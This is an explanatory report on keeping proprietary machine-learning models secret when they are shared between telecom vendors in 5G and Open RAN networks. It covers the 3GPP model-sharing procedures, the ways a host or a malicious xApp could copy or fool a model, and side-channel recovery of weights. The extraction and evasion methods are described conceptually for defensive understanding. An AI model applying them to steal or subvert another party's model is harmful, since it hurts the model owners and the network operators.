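# Protecting Proprietary Machine-Learning Models in Multi-Vendor Systems

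## Multi-vendor systems and what a model owner stands to lose

A proprietary machine-learning model is a trained program whose owner sells the use of it while keeping its details secret. Those details are harder to keep secret in a multi-vendor system, where the model has to work inside or alongside equipment from other companies, some of which sell competing products. In a mobile network, for example, vendor A might train a model that predicts how busy parts of the network will be in an hour. The operator, which runs the network, buys its equipment from several suppliers and has bought its analytics software from vendor B. Vendor A's model therefore runs inside vendor B's product, on the operator's data, and the operator's other systems use the predictions to decide where to send traffic.

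This arrangement is fairly ordinary. 3GPP's *Nnwdaf Services Description*, part of the 5G specifications, includes load predictions among the standard analytics of a 5G network, for single network functions and for whole areas. Under the same specification, the function that trains a model sends the address of the model file to the function that will run it. Vendor B's product fetches the file, and vendor B now holds a model that vendor A may have spent a great deal to make. Vendor B may well sell a load predictor of its own. Vendor A is the *model owner* and vendor B is the *host*.

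### What a model is made of

Suppose the model were very simple and predicted load from two numbers, the current load and the load at the target hour last week. It multiplies the first by 0.7 and the second by 0.3, then adds the results. If load is 60% now and was 80% last week, the prediction is 42 + 24 = 66%. The numbers 0.7 and 0.3 are the model's *weights*. The layout of the calculation (two inputs, a multiplication for each, one sum) is its *architecture*. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between them. One layer with 20 inputs and 64 outputs has 1,280 weights.

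A program sets the weights during *training*. It repeatedly runs the model on past examples, compares the predictions with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers do a good deal of work before and after training. *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, describes how they use expert knowledge and statistics to choose the *features*, the inputs they compute from raw data. A feature might be the mean or variance of a measurement over a time window, or a combination of other features. The engineers then check the trained model on data they held back, and may need a separate test bed because a phone network is critical infrastructure.

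*Inference* is running the finished model on new data. It requires only the architecture, the weights and the right inputs, so a thief can start using a stolen model immediately.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone who cannot see the 0.7 and the 0.3 could still feed in a few thousand pairs of loads, record the predictions, and train a second model to reproduce them. Engineers legitimately use distillation to compress a large model into a smaller one, but distilling a model without permission is a way of copying it. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that many AI providers forbid this in their terms of service.

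### The 5G core and Open RAN

The vendor A and vendor B case arises in the core network, the part of a mobile network that routes calls, authenticates users and handles billing. In 5G, the core is a collection of software functions that offer services to one another under specifications from 3GPP, a coalition of telecoms standards organisations. The most relevant function here is the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), which produces statistics and predictions. 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description* divides it into the MTLF, which trains and supplies models, and the AnLF, which runs them and delivers the results. An NWDAF can contain either or both, so an operator can take the trainer from one vendor and the runner from another. Trained models can also be stored in a repository, the ADRF. 3GPP's *ADRF* entry in the architecture specification covers the storage and retrieval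 of model files. The NRF is the core's directory. According to 3GPP's *NRF Services*, it registers the other functions, helps them find each other and issues the access tokens they present when requesting a service. An MTLF can register a list of the vendors that may retrieve its models, so the standard is clearly designed to let companies share models.

The other half, the radio access network (RAN), consists of the antennas and base stations that link phones to the core. *Evaluating the Security of Open Radio Access Networks* (Mimran, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) explains that one vendor traditionally supplied the whole RAN and defined the interfaces between its parts. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, instead publishes open interfaces so that an operator can mix radio and processing units from different suppliers. Its architecture adds two software controllers that run third-party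 applications. The near-real-time controller works in loops of roughly 10 milliseconds or more and runs *xApps*, while the slower one works in loops of a second or more and runs *rApps*. Many of these applications contain machine-learning models for jobs such as steering traffic or classifying interference. A model owner in Open RAN therefore tends to deliver a whole application with the model inside it.

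### What the owner keeps secret

The most obvious thing a model owner can lose is the weights. A competitor who gets both the weights and the architecture has the working model without the cost of developing it. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) attributes much of that cost to collecting training data and debugging the model.

An architecture must be trained before it can make useful predictions, but knowing it spares a competitor from trying designs that failed and makes an attacker's work easier. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes *white-box* attackers, who know everything about a system, from *black-box* attackers, who can at most send inputs and read answers. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights falls between the two.

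Much of the expert knowledge behind a model goes into choosing its input features. Two vendors may have access to the same hundreds of raw measurements, but the one that knows which twenty to use, and over what time window, has the better product. An attacker who learns the features also learns which measurements are worth tampering with.

The training data and the recipe (how the owner cleaned the data, what error it minimised, when it stopped training) probably matter most over the long run. Traffic patterns change, so stolen weights become outdated, and a competitor that has only the weights must steal again or learn to train a replacement. The data and the recipe would let it train the next version itself. The data may also describe the operator's network and its subscribers, so a theft could harm them as well as the model owner.

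Decision thresholds are of little use to a competitor but very useful to an attacker. For example, a model might score phones for abnormal behaviour, such as helping to flood a service with junk traffic to knock it offline. If the alarm goes off at 0.9, an attacker who knows that can aim for a score of 0.89. Some thresholds are not the model owner's secret, however, because in the 5G core a function that subscribes to analytics can set its own reporting threshold.

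### Four ways to use another company's model

The owner reveals more or fewer of these secrets depending on how the two companies connect. The owner can *send the file*, as vendor A did. The host then has the architecture and weights. It must also know the features, because its software computes them before running the model.

The owner can instead deliver a packaged application that runs on the host's platform, as an xApp does. The host then needs only to start the model, not to understand it. But the package still sits on the host's machine and in its memory, and there is no good way to hide ordinary software from whoever controls the computer it runs on. Packaging the model therefore adds less protection over sending the file than it appears to.

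With *remote queries*, the model stays on the owner's computers, and the customer sends inputs and gets answers back. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual set-up at cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, typically with a charge for each query. However, the customer has to send its data to the owner, and an operator may object to that even more than the owner objects to sending the model file. The answers also reveal information about the model, and they reveal more when they include a confidence value, which the 5G analytics services allow.

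The remaining way is *pairing*, where one part of the calculation runs on one company's equipment and the rest on another's. 3GPP's *AI/ML model transfer in 5GS* includes a simple version that splits a single model. A phone runs the model up to a certain layer and sends the intermediate numbers to the network, which finishes the calculation and returns the result. In a *two-sided model*, the halves come from different vendors, say a phone maker and a network supplier, and neither half is useful unless it matches the other. Each vendor would like to keep its half secret but has to reveal enough for the other to build a matching one.

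| Way of use | Who can see the architecture and weights | Who sees the inputs | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the file | Owner and host | Host | Host |
| Running on the host's platform | Owner; also the host, if it opens the package or reads the memory | Host and the owner's application | Host and the owner's application; perhaps other applications on the platform |
| Remote queries | Owner | Owner and customer | Owner and customer |
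| Pairing | Each vendor, for its own half | The side that holds the first half; the other side gets intermediate numbers | The side that holds the second half, and anyone it passes them to |

The table has no column for the operator because what the operator can see varies. An operator that runs the machines itself can often see whatever the host can.

### Disclosure, extraction and re-engineering

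*Disclosure* happens when a secret detail reaches someone the owner did not authorise to have it. It can be accidental, and the recipient may never use the detail. *Model extraction* means obtaining a working copy of a model, or its secret details, without the owner's permission. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. NIST describes an attacker who learns about the architecture and weights by sending queries, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) likewise treats extraction as replication through a limited number of queries. The broad sense is more useful for a model that passes between companies, because copying the file off a server does the owner the same harm.

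*Re-engineering* means working out how a model is built or behaves in order to rebuild, alter or attack it. Vendor B received vendor A's file with permission, so it has not extracted anything, but it can still analyze the model to improve its own. Rules about who may fetch the file do not prevent this.

A *substitute model* is a copy trained to imitate the original. Its quality can mean accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, or *fidelity*, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, even when that answer is wrong. If the original is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no test cases, a rival model that is right on all 100 has a fidelity of only 90%. A competitor who wants a product to sell should prefer the rival, but an attacker would usually prefer a copy that reproduces the original's mistakes.

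The reason is that an attacker can use a copy to find inputs that the original gets wrong. The two-number model described earlier predicted a load of 66%. If the operator moves traffic away from any area whose predicted load passes 70%, an attacker could try to trigger that move by falsifying one reading. Anyone who knows the weights can see that adding 6 points to the current load is enough (6 × 0.7 = 4.2), while last week's figure would need more than 13. With a neural network, the attacker uses calculus to work out how much a small change in each input moves the output, then changes the inputs that move it most. Researchers call the result an *adversarial example*, an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the model answer wrongly.

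An attacker who doesn't have the weights can train a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original, where they often work. NIST reports one explanation from the research literature, that different models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries. In one of NIST's examples, researchers trained a substitute for the email filter of the security company Proofpoint and used what they learned to get past the real one. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) applies this method to mobile networks. The attacker collects the inputs and final decisions of an xApp or rApp, trains a substitute on them, and uses it to create the misleading inputs. The attack works better when the substitute's predictions are closer to the original's.

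Hiding a model's weights makes such an attack harder but does not make the model more robust. According to NIST, newer methods can fool a classifier through queries alone, typically fewer than 1,000, and some attackers train a group of substitute models without querying the target. A good copy lets an attacker make every failed attempt on their own machines, where the owner's monitoring will not catch it.

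### Who might do it

An *outsider* starts with the least access, with no account, no file and no software on the platform. They have to break in or influence the model through its inputs, which in a mobile network can take only a radio transmitter. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) lists fake phones and jammers among the possible routes.

A *customer* has paid for answers and can collect as many as its contract and budget allow. Up to a point, its queries are normal use, so they don't look suspicious.

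*Another application on the same platform* is a cheap route for an attacker. The same paper argues that planting a malicious xApp costs very little compared with jamming or setting up fake network nodes, and likens the risk to malicious apps that slip into phone app stores. Such an xApp may be able to read, or even change, data that other applications rely on. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) describes a malicious xApp that attacks the data another xApp's model reads from the controller's database.

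A compromised repository exposes every model stored in it. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) says that the ADRF cannot be considered fully trusted because it could be compromised, and that the models in it are "generally proprietary".

The *host vendor* is the hardest adversary to plan for. It has a legitimate reason to hold the model, often has engineers who understand it, and may sell a rival product. Most hosts presumably behave, but the usual network security check, whether a party has permission to connect, would not stop one that misbehaved, because the host already has permission.

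## How a model passes from one vendor to another in a 5G core network

Release 17 of the 3GPP specifications split the NWDAF into the MTLF, which trains models, and the AnLF, which runs them. It limited model provisioning to a single vendor. An operator could own analytics functions from vendors A and B, but A's MTLF could not send a model to B's AnLF, so the model owner and the host were always the same company.

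Release 18 removed that limit. An MTLF can supply models to other vendors' functions if its own vendor has listed those vendors as permitted. The release also extended the ADRF to store models as well as data. A model can therefore end up on equipment from two other companies, the host and the supplier of the ADRF, so 3GPP needed a way to control which functions may fetch it.

### Why ordinary permissions were not enough

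3GPP's security group studied the transfer of models between vendors in TR 33.738 (2023), which describes models as "generally proprietary" and the Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF) as not fully trusted. Key Issue 3 of the study covers storing and sharing models.

The existing permission system was too coarse for sharing models. Functions in the 5G core use OAuth 2.0, a common standard for access tokens. The NRF issues signed tokens that specify the holder, the service and an expiry time. But an ordinary token covers a whole service, or one operation within it. A token for retrieving models from the ADRF would work for every model stored there, and the ADRF could not check whether a model's owner wanted the caller to have it.

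3GPP drew three requirements from this. The network must protect a model all the way from the function that produced it to the function that uses it. Any function that stores a model must be able to check that the owner has authorized the caller. The authorization must come from the function that produced the model. These requirements cover delivery and don't restrict what the receiving function does with the model afterwards.

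### One exchange, step by step

The procedure that 3GPP eventually adopted is in its 5G security specification, TS 33.501. ETSI's *TS 133 501* (2024) is the European edition of the Release 18 text. An example with three vendors shows how the procedure works. Vendor A owns two models, a load predictor and a detector of abnormal phone behaviour. Vendors B and C sell analytics software that could run either model, and C also supplied the operator's ADRF. Vendor A has agreed to let B use both models but C only the detector.

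First, the functions register with the NRF. B's and C's AnLFs each register a *vendor ID*, which identifies the company that supplied the function. A's MTLF registers an *interoperability indicator* for each type of analytics. Despite its name, the indicator is simply a list of the vendors that may retrieve A's models:

| Type of analytics | Vendors on A's list |
|---|---|
| Load prediction | B |
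| Abnormal behaviour | B, C |

A's MTLF then encrypts the load predictor and sends the ADRF a request to store it. The request can include a list of the individual functions that may retrieve the model. If A leaves the list out, only the MTLF that stored the model can retrieve it. The ADRF replies with the file's address in the repository.

When B's AnLF needs a load predictor, it queries the NRF for functions that offer one and finds A's MTLF. It then requests a token from the NRF, giving its vendor ID and the identifier for load prediction. The NRF finds B on A's list of vendors approved for load prediction and issues a token that names that type of analytics. The NRF rejects the same request from C's AnLF because C is not on the list. C can still get a token for abnormal behaviour, but can't use it to fetch the load predictor, because A's MTLF checks which analytics the token names.

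B's AnLF now presents its token to A's MTLF, which authenticates the AnLF, verifies the token and selects a model. This second check is more specific than the NRF's. Suppose A has an old load predictor and a new one, and B has paid only for the old one. The NRF cannot distinguish between them because A's list covers load prediction as a whole, but the MTLF can, so it offers B the old one. The MTLF also adds B's AnLF to the list of functions that may retrieve this model and sends the new list to the ADRF, which accepts the change only from the MTLF that stored the model.

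However, A's MTLF cannot verify B's vendor ID itself. ETSI notes that the MTLF relies on the NRF for this. If C registered a function under B's vendor ID, the vendor check would therefore pass. The operator, which runs the NRF, has to make sure that each function registers under the correct vendor ID.

To collect the file, B's AnLF gets a second token from the NRF, this time for the ADRF. The ADRF checks the token, confirms that B's AnLF is on the model's list, and returns the file's address. Alternatively, A's MTLF can give B the address directly, which skips the second token and the ADRF's check of the list. 3GPP leaves the download method to implementers, so a badly built system using this shorter route might give the file to anyone who learned the address.

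Finally, B's AnLF downloads the file and decrypts it, using whatever method A has chosen. C has been refused a token for the load predictor, but it built the repository that holds the file. If C can read the repository's storage, it can get the file without a token, and only the encryption protects the load predictor.

### When one vendor fetches a model for another

An AnLF can obtain the model through another MTLF instead of directly from the owner, so the model then passes through an extra company's software. ETSI includes two further checks for this case. The NRF verifies that the AnLF's vendor is on the owner's list and that the intermediary MTLF's list is a subset of the owner's.

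Suppose B also has an MTLF, and B's list for load prediction names B and C, while A's list names only B. Because B's list includes a company that A's does not, the NRF refuses B's MTLF a token for A's load predictor, even if B wants the model only for itself. B has to take C off its list before its MTLF can fetch the model.

A later request for the same model is harder to control, because B's MTLF already has a copy. Under the procedure, A's MTLF checks the new user's token and B's MTLF refuses the request if the check fails, so A has to rely on B to comply.

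It's also unclear how widely vendors support this arrangement. A Release 18 copy of 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning*, part of the analytics architecture specification TS 23.288, still includes a note that the release does not support sharing between multiple MTLFs. That does not fit well with the security steps above, so an operator that wants to use them should probably ask its vendors which version of each specification they have implemented.

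### The proposals 3GPP compared

The 2023 study contains nine proposals for Key Issue 3, each with an evaluation. They differ mainly in which part of the exchange they protect.

The simplest, Solution 1, uses fields that the NRF already supports. The owner lists which function types or individual functions may call the model-retrieval operation, and the NRF issues tokens only to those. 3GPP records two weaknesses. The permission covers models in general, so A would have to give C's AnLF access to both its models or to neither. Also, when the ADRF returns a model's address instead of the file, the permission protects the address but not the model stored there.

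Solutions 2 and 4 encrypt the model and leave the keys with the owner's MTLF. In Solution 2, the MTLF encrypts the file before storing it in the ADRF. When an AnLF presents a valid token, the MTLF sends it the key and a credential for retrieving the file. The ADRF, or a cloud company that runs it, has only the encrypted version. 3GPP left key renewal and revocation out of this proposal and never finished evaluating it. 3GPP also acknowledges that the "one-time" credential can serve as an ordinary, reusable token.

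Solution 4 adds a time limit. For each model, the MTLF creates an encryption key, a second key for detecting changes to the file, and an expiry time. When the time runs out, the ADRF deletes the model and the MTLF deletes the keys. However, messages in the core can pass through a *service communication proxy*, a relay between functions, and the standard protection then covers each leg separately. 3GPP notes that the keys may then lack end-to-end protection, so the relay could read them. Solution 7 avoids this by encrypting the model's key with the AnLF's public key, so that only the AnLF can recover it. This requires some extra processing at both ends.

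Solution 10 is meant to prevent someone from using a leaked address to download a model. After authorizing an AnLF, the MTLF asks the ADRF for a single-use address and sends it to the AnLF. Once the model has been downloaded, the address no longer works. The proposal applies only to downloads by address, and it doesn't specify how the ADRF should create the address or how the owner should encrypt the model.

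Solutions 11 to 13 all compare the host's vendor ID with the owner's list, but in different places. In Solution 11 the NRF checks before the AnLF contacts the MTLF and again before the AnLF contacts the ADRF. Solution 12 is for models that stay in the owner's MTLF, so one check at the NRF is enough. In Solution 13 the MTLF looks up the AnLF's registered vendor ID in the NRF, compares it with its own list, and tells the ADRF which individual functions to accept.

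All three proposals depend on vendor IDs being genuine. 3GPP assumed that the NRF could verify the IDs and deferred the method to a different study. It also left encryption to the vendors, so it did not specify how the proposals would meet its requirement to protect the model between producer and user.

Applied to the example, the proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Keeps the load predictor from C's analytics software? | Keeps it from C's repository? | Stops B from copying it after delivery? |
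|---|---|---|---|
| Service-level permission (Solution 1) | Only by refusing C the detector too | No | No |
| Encryption with the owner's keys (Solutions 2 and 4) | Yes, if A withholds the key | Yes | No |
| One-time addresses (Solution 10) | Yes, through the vendor check that comes first | Only if A adds encryption | No |
| Vendor-ID checks (Solutions 11 to 13) | Yes, if vendor IDs are genuine | Only if A adds encryption | No |

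### What 3GPP adopted

3GPP combined several of these ideas. A January 2023 draft of the conclusion, proposed by 3GPP delegates, draws on Solutions 1, 2, 7 and 10 to 13. The final version, in clause 7.3 of the study, divides the decision among three functions. The NRF checks whether the host's vendor is on the owner's list for that type of analytics, the owner's MTLF decides about the individual model, and the ADRF follows the MTLF's decision.

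Solutions 3 and 7 would have made the NRF's check more precise by putting the identifier of a single model in the token. The owner would then have had to register the permissions for every model with the NRF and update them whenever it added one. Under the scheme 3GPP adopted, the owner registers one list for each type of analytics and handles permissions for individual models itself. This is less work, and the operator's NRF does not need a record of which customer has bought which version of a model.

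Clause 7.3 requires the owner to encrypt the model before storing it. The only exception is when a single vendor's system includes both the MTLF and the ADRF, and both sit inside one operator security domain. In the example, C made the ADRF, so A has to encrypt the model. If A had supplied the ADRF as part of the same system, it could have stored the model unencrypted.

The next sentence of the clause says only that the "trust model" between the parties *can* require encrypted storage, and it leaves the operator and the suppliers of the three functions to settle that trust model when they build the system. ETSI repeats both sentences in TS 33.501. Since the first sentence reads like a requirement but the second makes encryption seem optional, an owner that wants to protect its model would do well to get encryption into the agreement rather than rely on the stricter reading.

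TS 33.501 also leaves the encryption method to the vendor and does not specify how the keys reach the host. Standard products from A and B can therefore find each other, exchange tokens and transfer the file, but B may still be unable to open it. The two companies first have to agree on a cipher and a way to deliver keys. Solutions 2, 4 and 7 all included a key delivery method, but 3GPP chose not to standardize one. The final procedure also omits the one-time address from Solution 10.

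The study left open whether the NRF should also look at the list of the function requesting a model. TS 33.501 settled the question by requiring this when the requester is an MTLF, and the subset check comes from that requirement.

TS 23.288 defines how vendor lists are registered and the services for storing, finding and retrieving models, while TS 33.501 adds the security checks. Under 3GPP's provisioning procedure, an operator can configure an AnLF with the MTLFs it should use, or the AnLF can discover them through the NRF. A request for a model can also include vendor-specific compatibility information, whose meaning the vendors must agree on between themselves.

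### What an authorized host can still do

B's AnLF has to decrypt the load predictor to run it, which gives B the unencrypted architecture and weights. In its evaluation of Solution 2, 3GPP acknowledges that both the owner and the consumer can read the model in clear text, but also claims that encryption prevents cloning and copying of models, including in networks with several vendors. That claim holds for a cloud company that only stores the encrypted file, but not for B, which can copy the decrypted model.

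No later step in the procedure would detect B copying the model. The NRF, the MTLF and the ADRF act only when a function sends them a request, and B can copy a file inside its own product without sending one. Vendor A can take B off its list, but that only prevents further downloads. The expiry time in Solution 4 would have removed the model from the ADRF and the keys from A's MTLF, but not B's decrypted copy.

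Removing B from the list still gives A some leverage over B as long as B cannot retrain the model itself, because B's copy will become outdated without A's updates.

Key Issue 4 of the study covers using the NWDAF to detect functions that misbehave after the network has authorized them. 3GPP notes there that authentication does not guarantee good behaviour later. The proposed evidence included failed token checks, unusual numbers of requests and malformed messages. These could expose a function that was attacking other functions, but a host that downloaded a model once with a valid token and studied it offline would look normal. 3GPP also decided not to write any specifications for Key Issue 4. Protection after decryption has to come from special hardware or from the contract between the vendors.

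### Shared training

Models also pass between vendors during *federated learning*, in which several MTLFs train one model together without pooling their data. One MTLF acts as the server and sends the current model to the others, which act as clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new version.

In ETSI's Release 18 text on federated learning, the NRF checks the server's vendor but not the client's. A server can recruit a client only if the server's vendor is on the client's list. This protects the client, whose updates could reveal something about its training data. The client's permission to receive the shared model is implicit, because a client can join only if the server selects it. A vendor that runs the server therefore has to choose its clients as carefully as it would choose hosts, since every client receives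 the model.

### Release 19 and after

Release 19 also lets the *location management function* (LMF), the part of the core that works out where a phone is, use a machine-learning model to do so. 3GPP studied the security of this in TR 33.784, then extended its Release 18 model-sharing procedure to the LMF in the Release 19 edition of TS 33.501, *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026). The LMF registers its vendor ID, and an MTLF that trains positioning models registers the vendors that may retrieve them.

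Another vendor's product may therefore hold the owner's model, with the same protection as before and the same gap in protection after decryption. Under separate privacy rules, the operator may need users' consent to collect data for training a positioning model, depending on regional law or the operator's policy. Locating a phone with the finished model requires only the existing location-privacy settings.

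Release 19 also added *vertical federated learning*, in which the participants hold different kinds of information about the same users. A mobile operator might know how a phone moves, for example, while a video company knows what its user watches. Applications run by companies outside the operator's network can participate through a gateway. 3GPP again provides for lists of compatible participants, but here the NRF does not have to check them. The specification also forbids sending network functions' internal identifiers through the gateway to recipients outside the operator's domain.

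Later work was still in draft in early 2026. The February draft of 3GPP's *TR 33.786* (2026) concerns services that help applications use machine learning over a mobile network. One of its two key issues is secure access to models, and its five proposed solutions include reusing existing mechanisms. The draft was at version 0.4.0, which means that the working group had not yet presented it to 3GPP's plenary.

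Another draft, 3GPP's *TR 22.850* (2025), catalogues the machine-learning work of all 3GPP working groups and lists the terminology of three of them separately. The groups probably need to do some tidying-up of this kind before they can write common rules. 3GPP is using Release 20 for its first 6G studies and plans the first 6G specifications for Release 21, so there is no 6G standard for sharing models yet.

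## What the host platform and other applications on it can read

Encryption protects vendor A's load predictor only until vendor B's software decrypts the file to run it. The model's weights, 0.7 and 0.3, then stay unencrypted in memory for as long as the model is in use, because the processor has to multiply by the actual values. The decryption key must also be on the machine, at least briefly.

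On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of programs running on it. Operators often run network software in containers or virtual machines, which separate programs from one another but not from the layer underneath. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) describes an attacker who takes over a server's operating system or container engine and so gains the control over everything running there that the company operating the server already has.

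Finding the model in memory or on disk is not especially hard. Most models come in a published file format, such as ONNX or TensorFlow Lite, because the software that runs them needs to locate each layer and identify its type and how its weights are arranged. Anyone who recognises the format can read the architecture and the weights, already labelled. An owner can invent a private format or scramble the file, but must then ship the software that decodes it. A determined host can study that software or read the model after it has been decoded.

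The models are also small. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* uses simple models because the near-real-time controller needs an answer in less than a second. Its two interference detectors have 163,922 and 6,546 parameters, which take up about 656 and 26 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter. An operator could not expect to catch the theft of such a model by watching for large file transfers.

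The copy may be harder to retrain than the original, because software often compiles a model for a particular chip, which can merge layers and round the weights. The file normally doesn't contain the training data or the training recipe.

### Models inside shipped products

Phone apps provide some of the best evidence of how often this kind of exposure leads to a usable copy of the model. The app's maker owns the model, but the user controls the phone it runs on, much as vendor B controls the server.

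Zhichuang Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41% did nothing to protect their models, so anyone who unpacked the app could take them. The others protected their models by encryption or other means. The researchers ran some of these apps and looked for the model after the app had decrypted it for use, which worked for 66% of the protected apps they tried. Many of the recovered models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

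The 66% figure is more relevant to vendor A, whose model arrives encrypted. It is probably not an upper limit, because the researchers used fairly simple methods and a competitor's engineers could spend months on a single valuable model.

Apps often ship a model in a form that can make predictions but cannot easily be changed. *THEMIS* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reconstructs an editable version and adds a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership. The tool succeeded for 81% of 403 apps from Google Play. It is meant to help owners, but a thief who wanted to rework a model would need the same reconstruction step. The 81% is not directly comparable with the 2021 figures, because the two studies chose their apps differently and defined success differently.

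An xApp vendor sells to a few known customers, so it would have few suspects after a leak. That may deter a host from copying a model, but it does not make copying technically harder. AI tools that can interpret compiled code have probably made copying easier, though it's unclear by how much.

### What an xApp shares with its neighbours

In Open RAN, a model can be held in several places before it makes a prediction. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes a *model catalogue*, which stores the model file with the list of selected features, and a *serving host*, which loads and runs the model. Anyone who can read the catalogue gets two of the owner's secrets, the model and the feature list. The standards for storing models are still expanding. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical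 Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) includes a new model-storage use case in the specifications for R1, the interface between rApps and their controller.

Another vendor's xApp should not be able to open the catalogue or the serving host's memory. But it may be able to see what goes into a model and what comes out. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* illustrates this with *traffic steering*, which means choosing the cell and the type of connection that will serve each phone. Several applications share the work:

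- A monitoring xApp collects radio measurements and writes them to the controller's shared database.
- A quality xApp reads the measurements for one phone, computes its features from them, and predicts the phone's data speed in its current cell and in the neighbouring ones.
- An anomaly xApp reads data from the same database and raises an alert if a phone behaves strangely.
- A steering xApp combines the predictions and alerts with the operator's policy, decides whether to move the phone, and passes the decision to another xApp that carries it out.

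Suppose the quality xApp contains vendor A's model and the anomaly xApp comes from vendor C. C's application needs the database to do its job, but if its permissions are too broad, it can also collect the raw measurements that A's model uses. To get the model's predictions, C has to find them in the database or intercept the messages between A's xApp and the steering xApp. The same paper points out that the controller's message routing does not check who sent a routing table. It discusses forged tables as a way to disrupt traffic steering, but a forged table could presumably also redirect A's predictions to C's application.

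The inputs and outputs contain information about the weights, though not the weights themselves. The paper outlines two ways a malicious xApp could use this information. It could collect data and look for relationships between the measurements and the model's decisions, or it could change the data and watch how the decisions respond. With the two-number load predictor, one change would be enough. If C lowers the recorded current load from 60% to 50% and the prediction drops from 66% to 59%, the first weight must be 0.7. A neural network would take far more observations. The paper does not test either method on a real model.

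Both methods depend on access to the shared database. The researchers assume that a malicious xApp can read and write to it, and they cite an O-RAN Alliance security study that found no authentication or authorization for such databases. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) makes the same assumption for the same reason. An operator that enforced separate permissions for each application would block much of this access.

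O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists encryption for the interfaces that link the two controllers to each other, to the base stations and to the management system. This keeps outsiders from reading the data in transit, but an xApp with permission to read the database still receives the data decrypted.

The slower controller has a similar problem. According to Riggio's *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (2026), rApps from different companies share one execution environment and can request measurements from across the network. Riggio is especially concerned about an honest rApp with more access than it needs. Monitoring software cannot reliably distinguish it from one that is hoarding data, because all of its requests are authorized. He also cites an earlier experiment in which a malicious rApp listened to streams of performance data without being detected. Model theft is not among his four main threats,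 but those streams could supply the inputs someone would need to copy a model.

### Which Open RAN experiments copied a model

Researchers have attacked xApps in several laboratory networks, but most of the attacks made a model give wrong answers and did not copy it.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* is the exception, because its attacker first trains candidate substitutes for the victim's model and keeps the one that imitates it best. The researchers attacked xApps on a working 4G and 5G test network with an open-source controller, and rApps on a commercial emulator. They report that the attacks work even when the attacker starts with no knowledge of the victim's model. The substitute imitates the model without reproducing the owner's file, and a competitor would also need it to perform well in a live network.

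The other experiments concern evasion or tampering. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* that small changes to data in the controller's shared database could greatly reduce the accuracy of an interference classifier. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, a malicious xApp made such changes on an over-the-air test network. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the larger of two models tested and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the smaller. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* considers an xApp that replaces letters in network messages with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a program reads as different characters.

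These experiments still matter to model owners because an xApp that can rewrite another model's inputs can usually read them too, so the attackers already had half of what they needed to train a substitute. However, the researchers generally assumed that the malicious xApp had database access, so the results show how much damage it could do, not how likely it is to get past an operator's checks.

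*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) looks at the opposite danger, a vendor that sells a model with a hidden backdoor. It also describes why models are worth stealing. Many operators can't afford to train a good control model, so the market for ready-trained ones from outside vendors is growing. Buyers have a good reason to inspect these models for backdoors, but sellers would like to prevent them from looking inside.

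### Learning about a model from timing, power and radio emissions

A program that cannot read a model's memory may still be able to measure the machine while the model runs. The time a calculation takes, the power it draws and the faint radio signals the chip gives off all depend on what the chip is doing. A *side channel* is any such unintended source of information.

The architecture is usually easier to recover than the weights. A layer with 20 inputs and 64 outputs needs 1,280 multiplications, while one with 64 inputs and 64 outputs needs 4,096. On a simple processor that does one multiplication at a time, the second layer takes about 3.2 times as long. The type of layer also affects the signal. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights repeatedly across its input, so its signal repeats too. An attacker with the same kind of chip can run candidate layers on it and see which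 ones produce a matching signal.

Weights are harder to recover because changing a weight from 0.7 to 0.6 does not change the number of multiplications. It slightly changes the power the chip draws, though, because the chip switches different bits. The attacker records the power draw over many runs with known inputs, predicts how it should vary for each possible value of a weight, and keeps the value whose prediction best fits the measurements. The differences are tiny, so this takes many precise measurements.

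Batina and colleagues (2019) showed in *CSI NN* that both kinds of recovery were possible. They measured the electromagnetic emissions of two small microcontrollers running neural networks, and recovered the number and size of the layers, the non-linear steps between them and the weights. Microcontrollers were a favourable target because they run a network almost one operation at a time. Graphics processors (GPUs) and dedicated AI accelerators do many operations at once, which mixes the signals.

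More recent work has separated them. *TPUXtract* (Kurian et al., 2025) used electromagnetic measurements of Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices, to recover each layer's type, size and other settings with a reported accuracy of 99.91%. The method builds its reference signals during the attack, so it also works on models the attacker has never seen. It recovers the architecture but not the weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath et al., 2025) extracted the weights of convolutional networks running on the GPU of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras.

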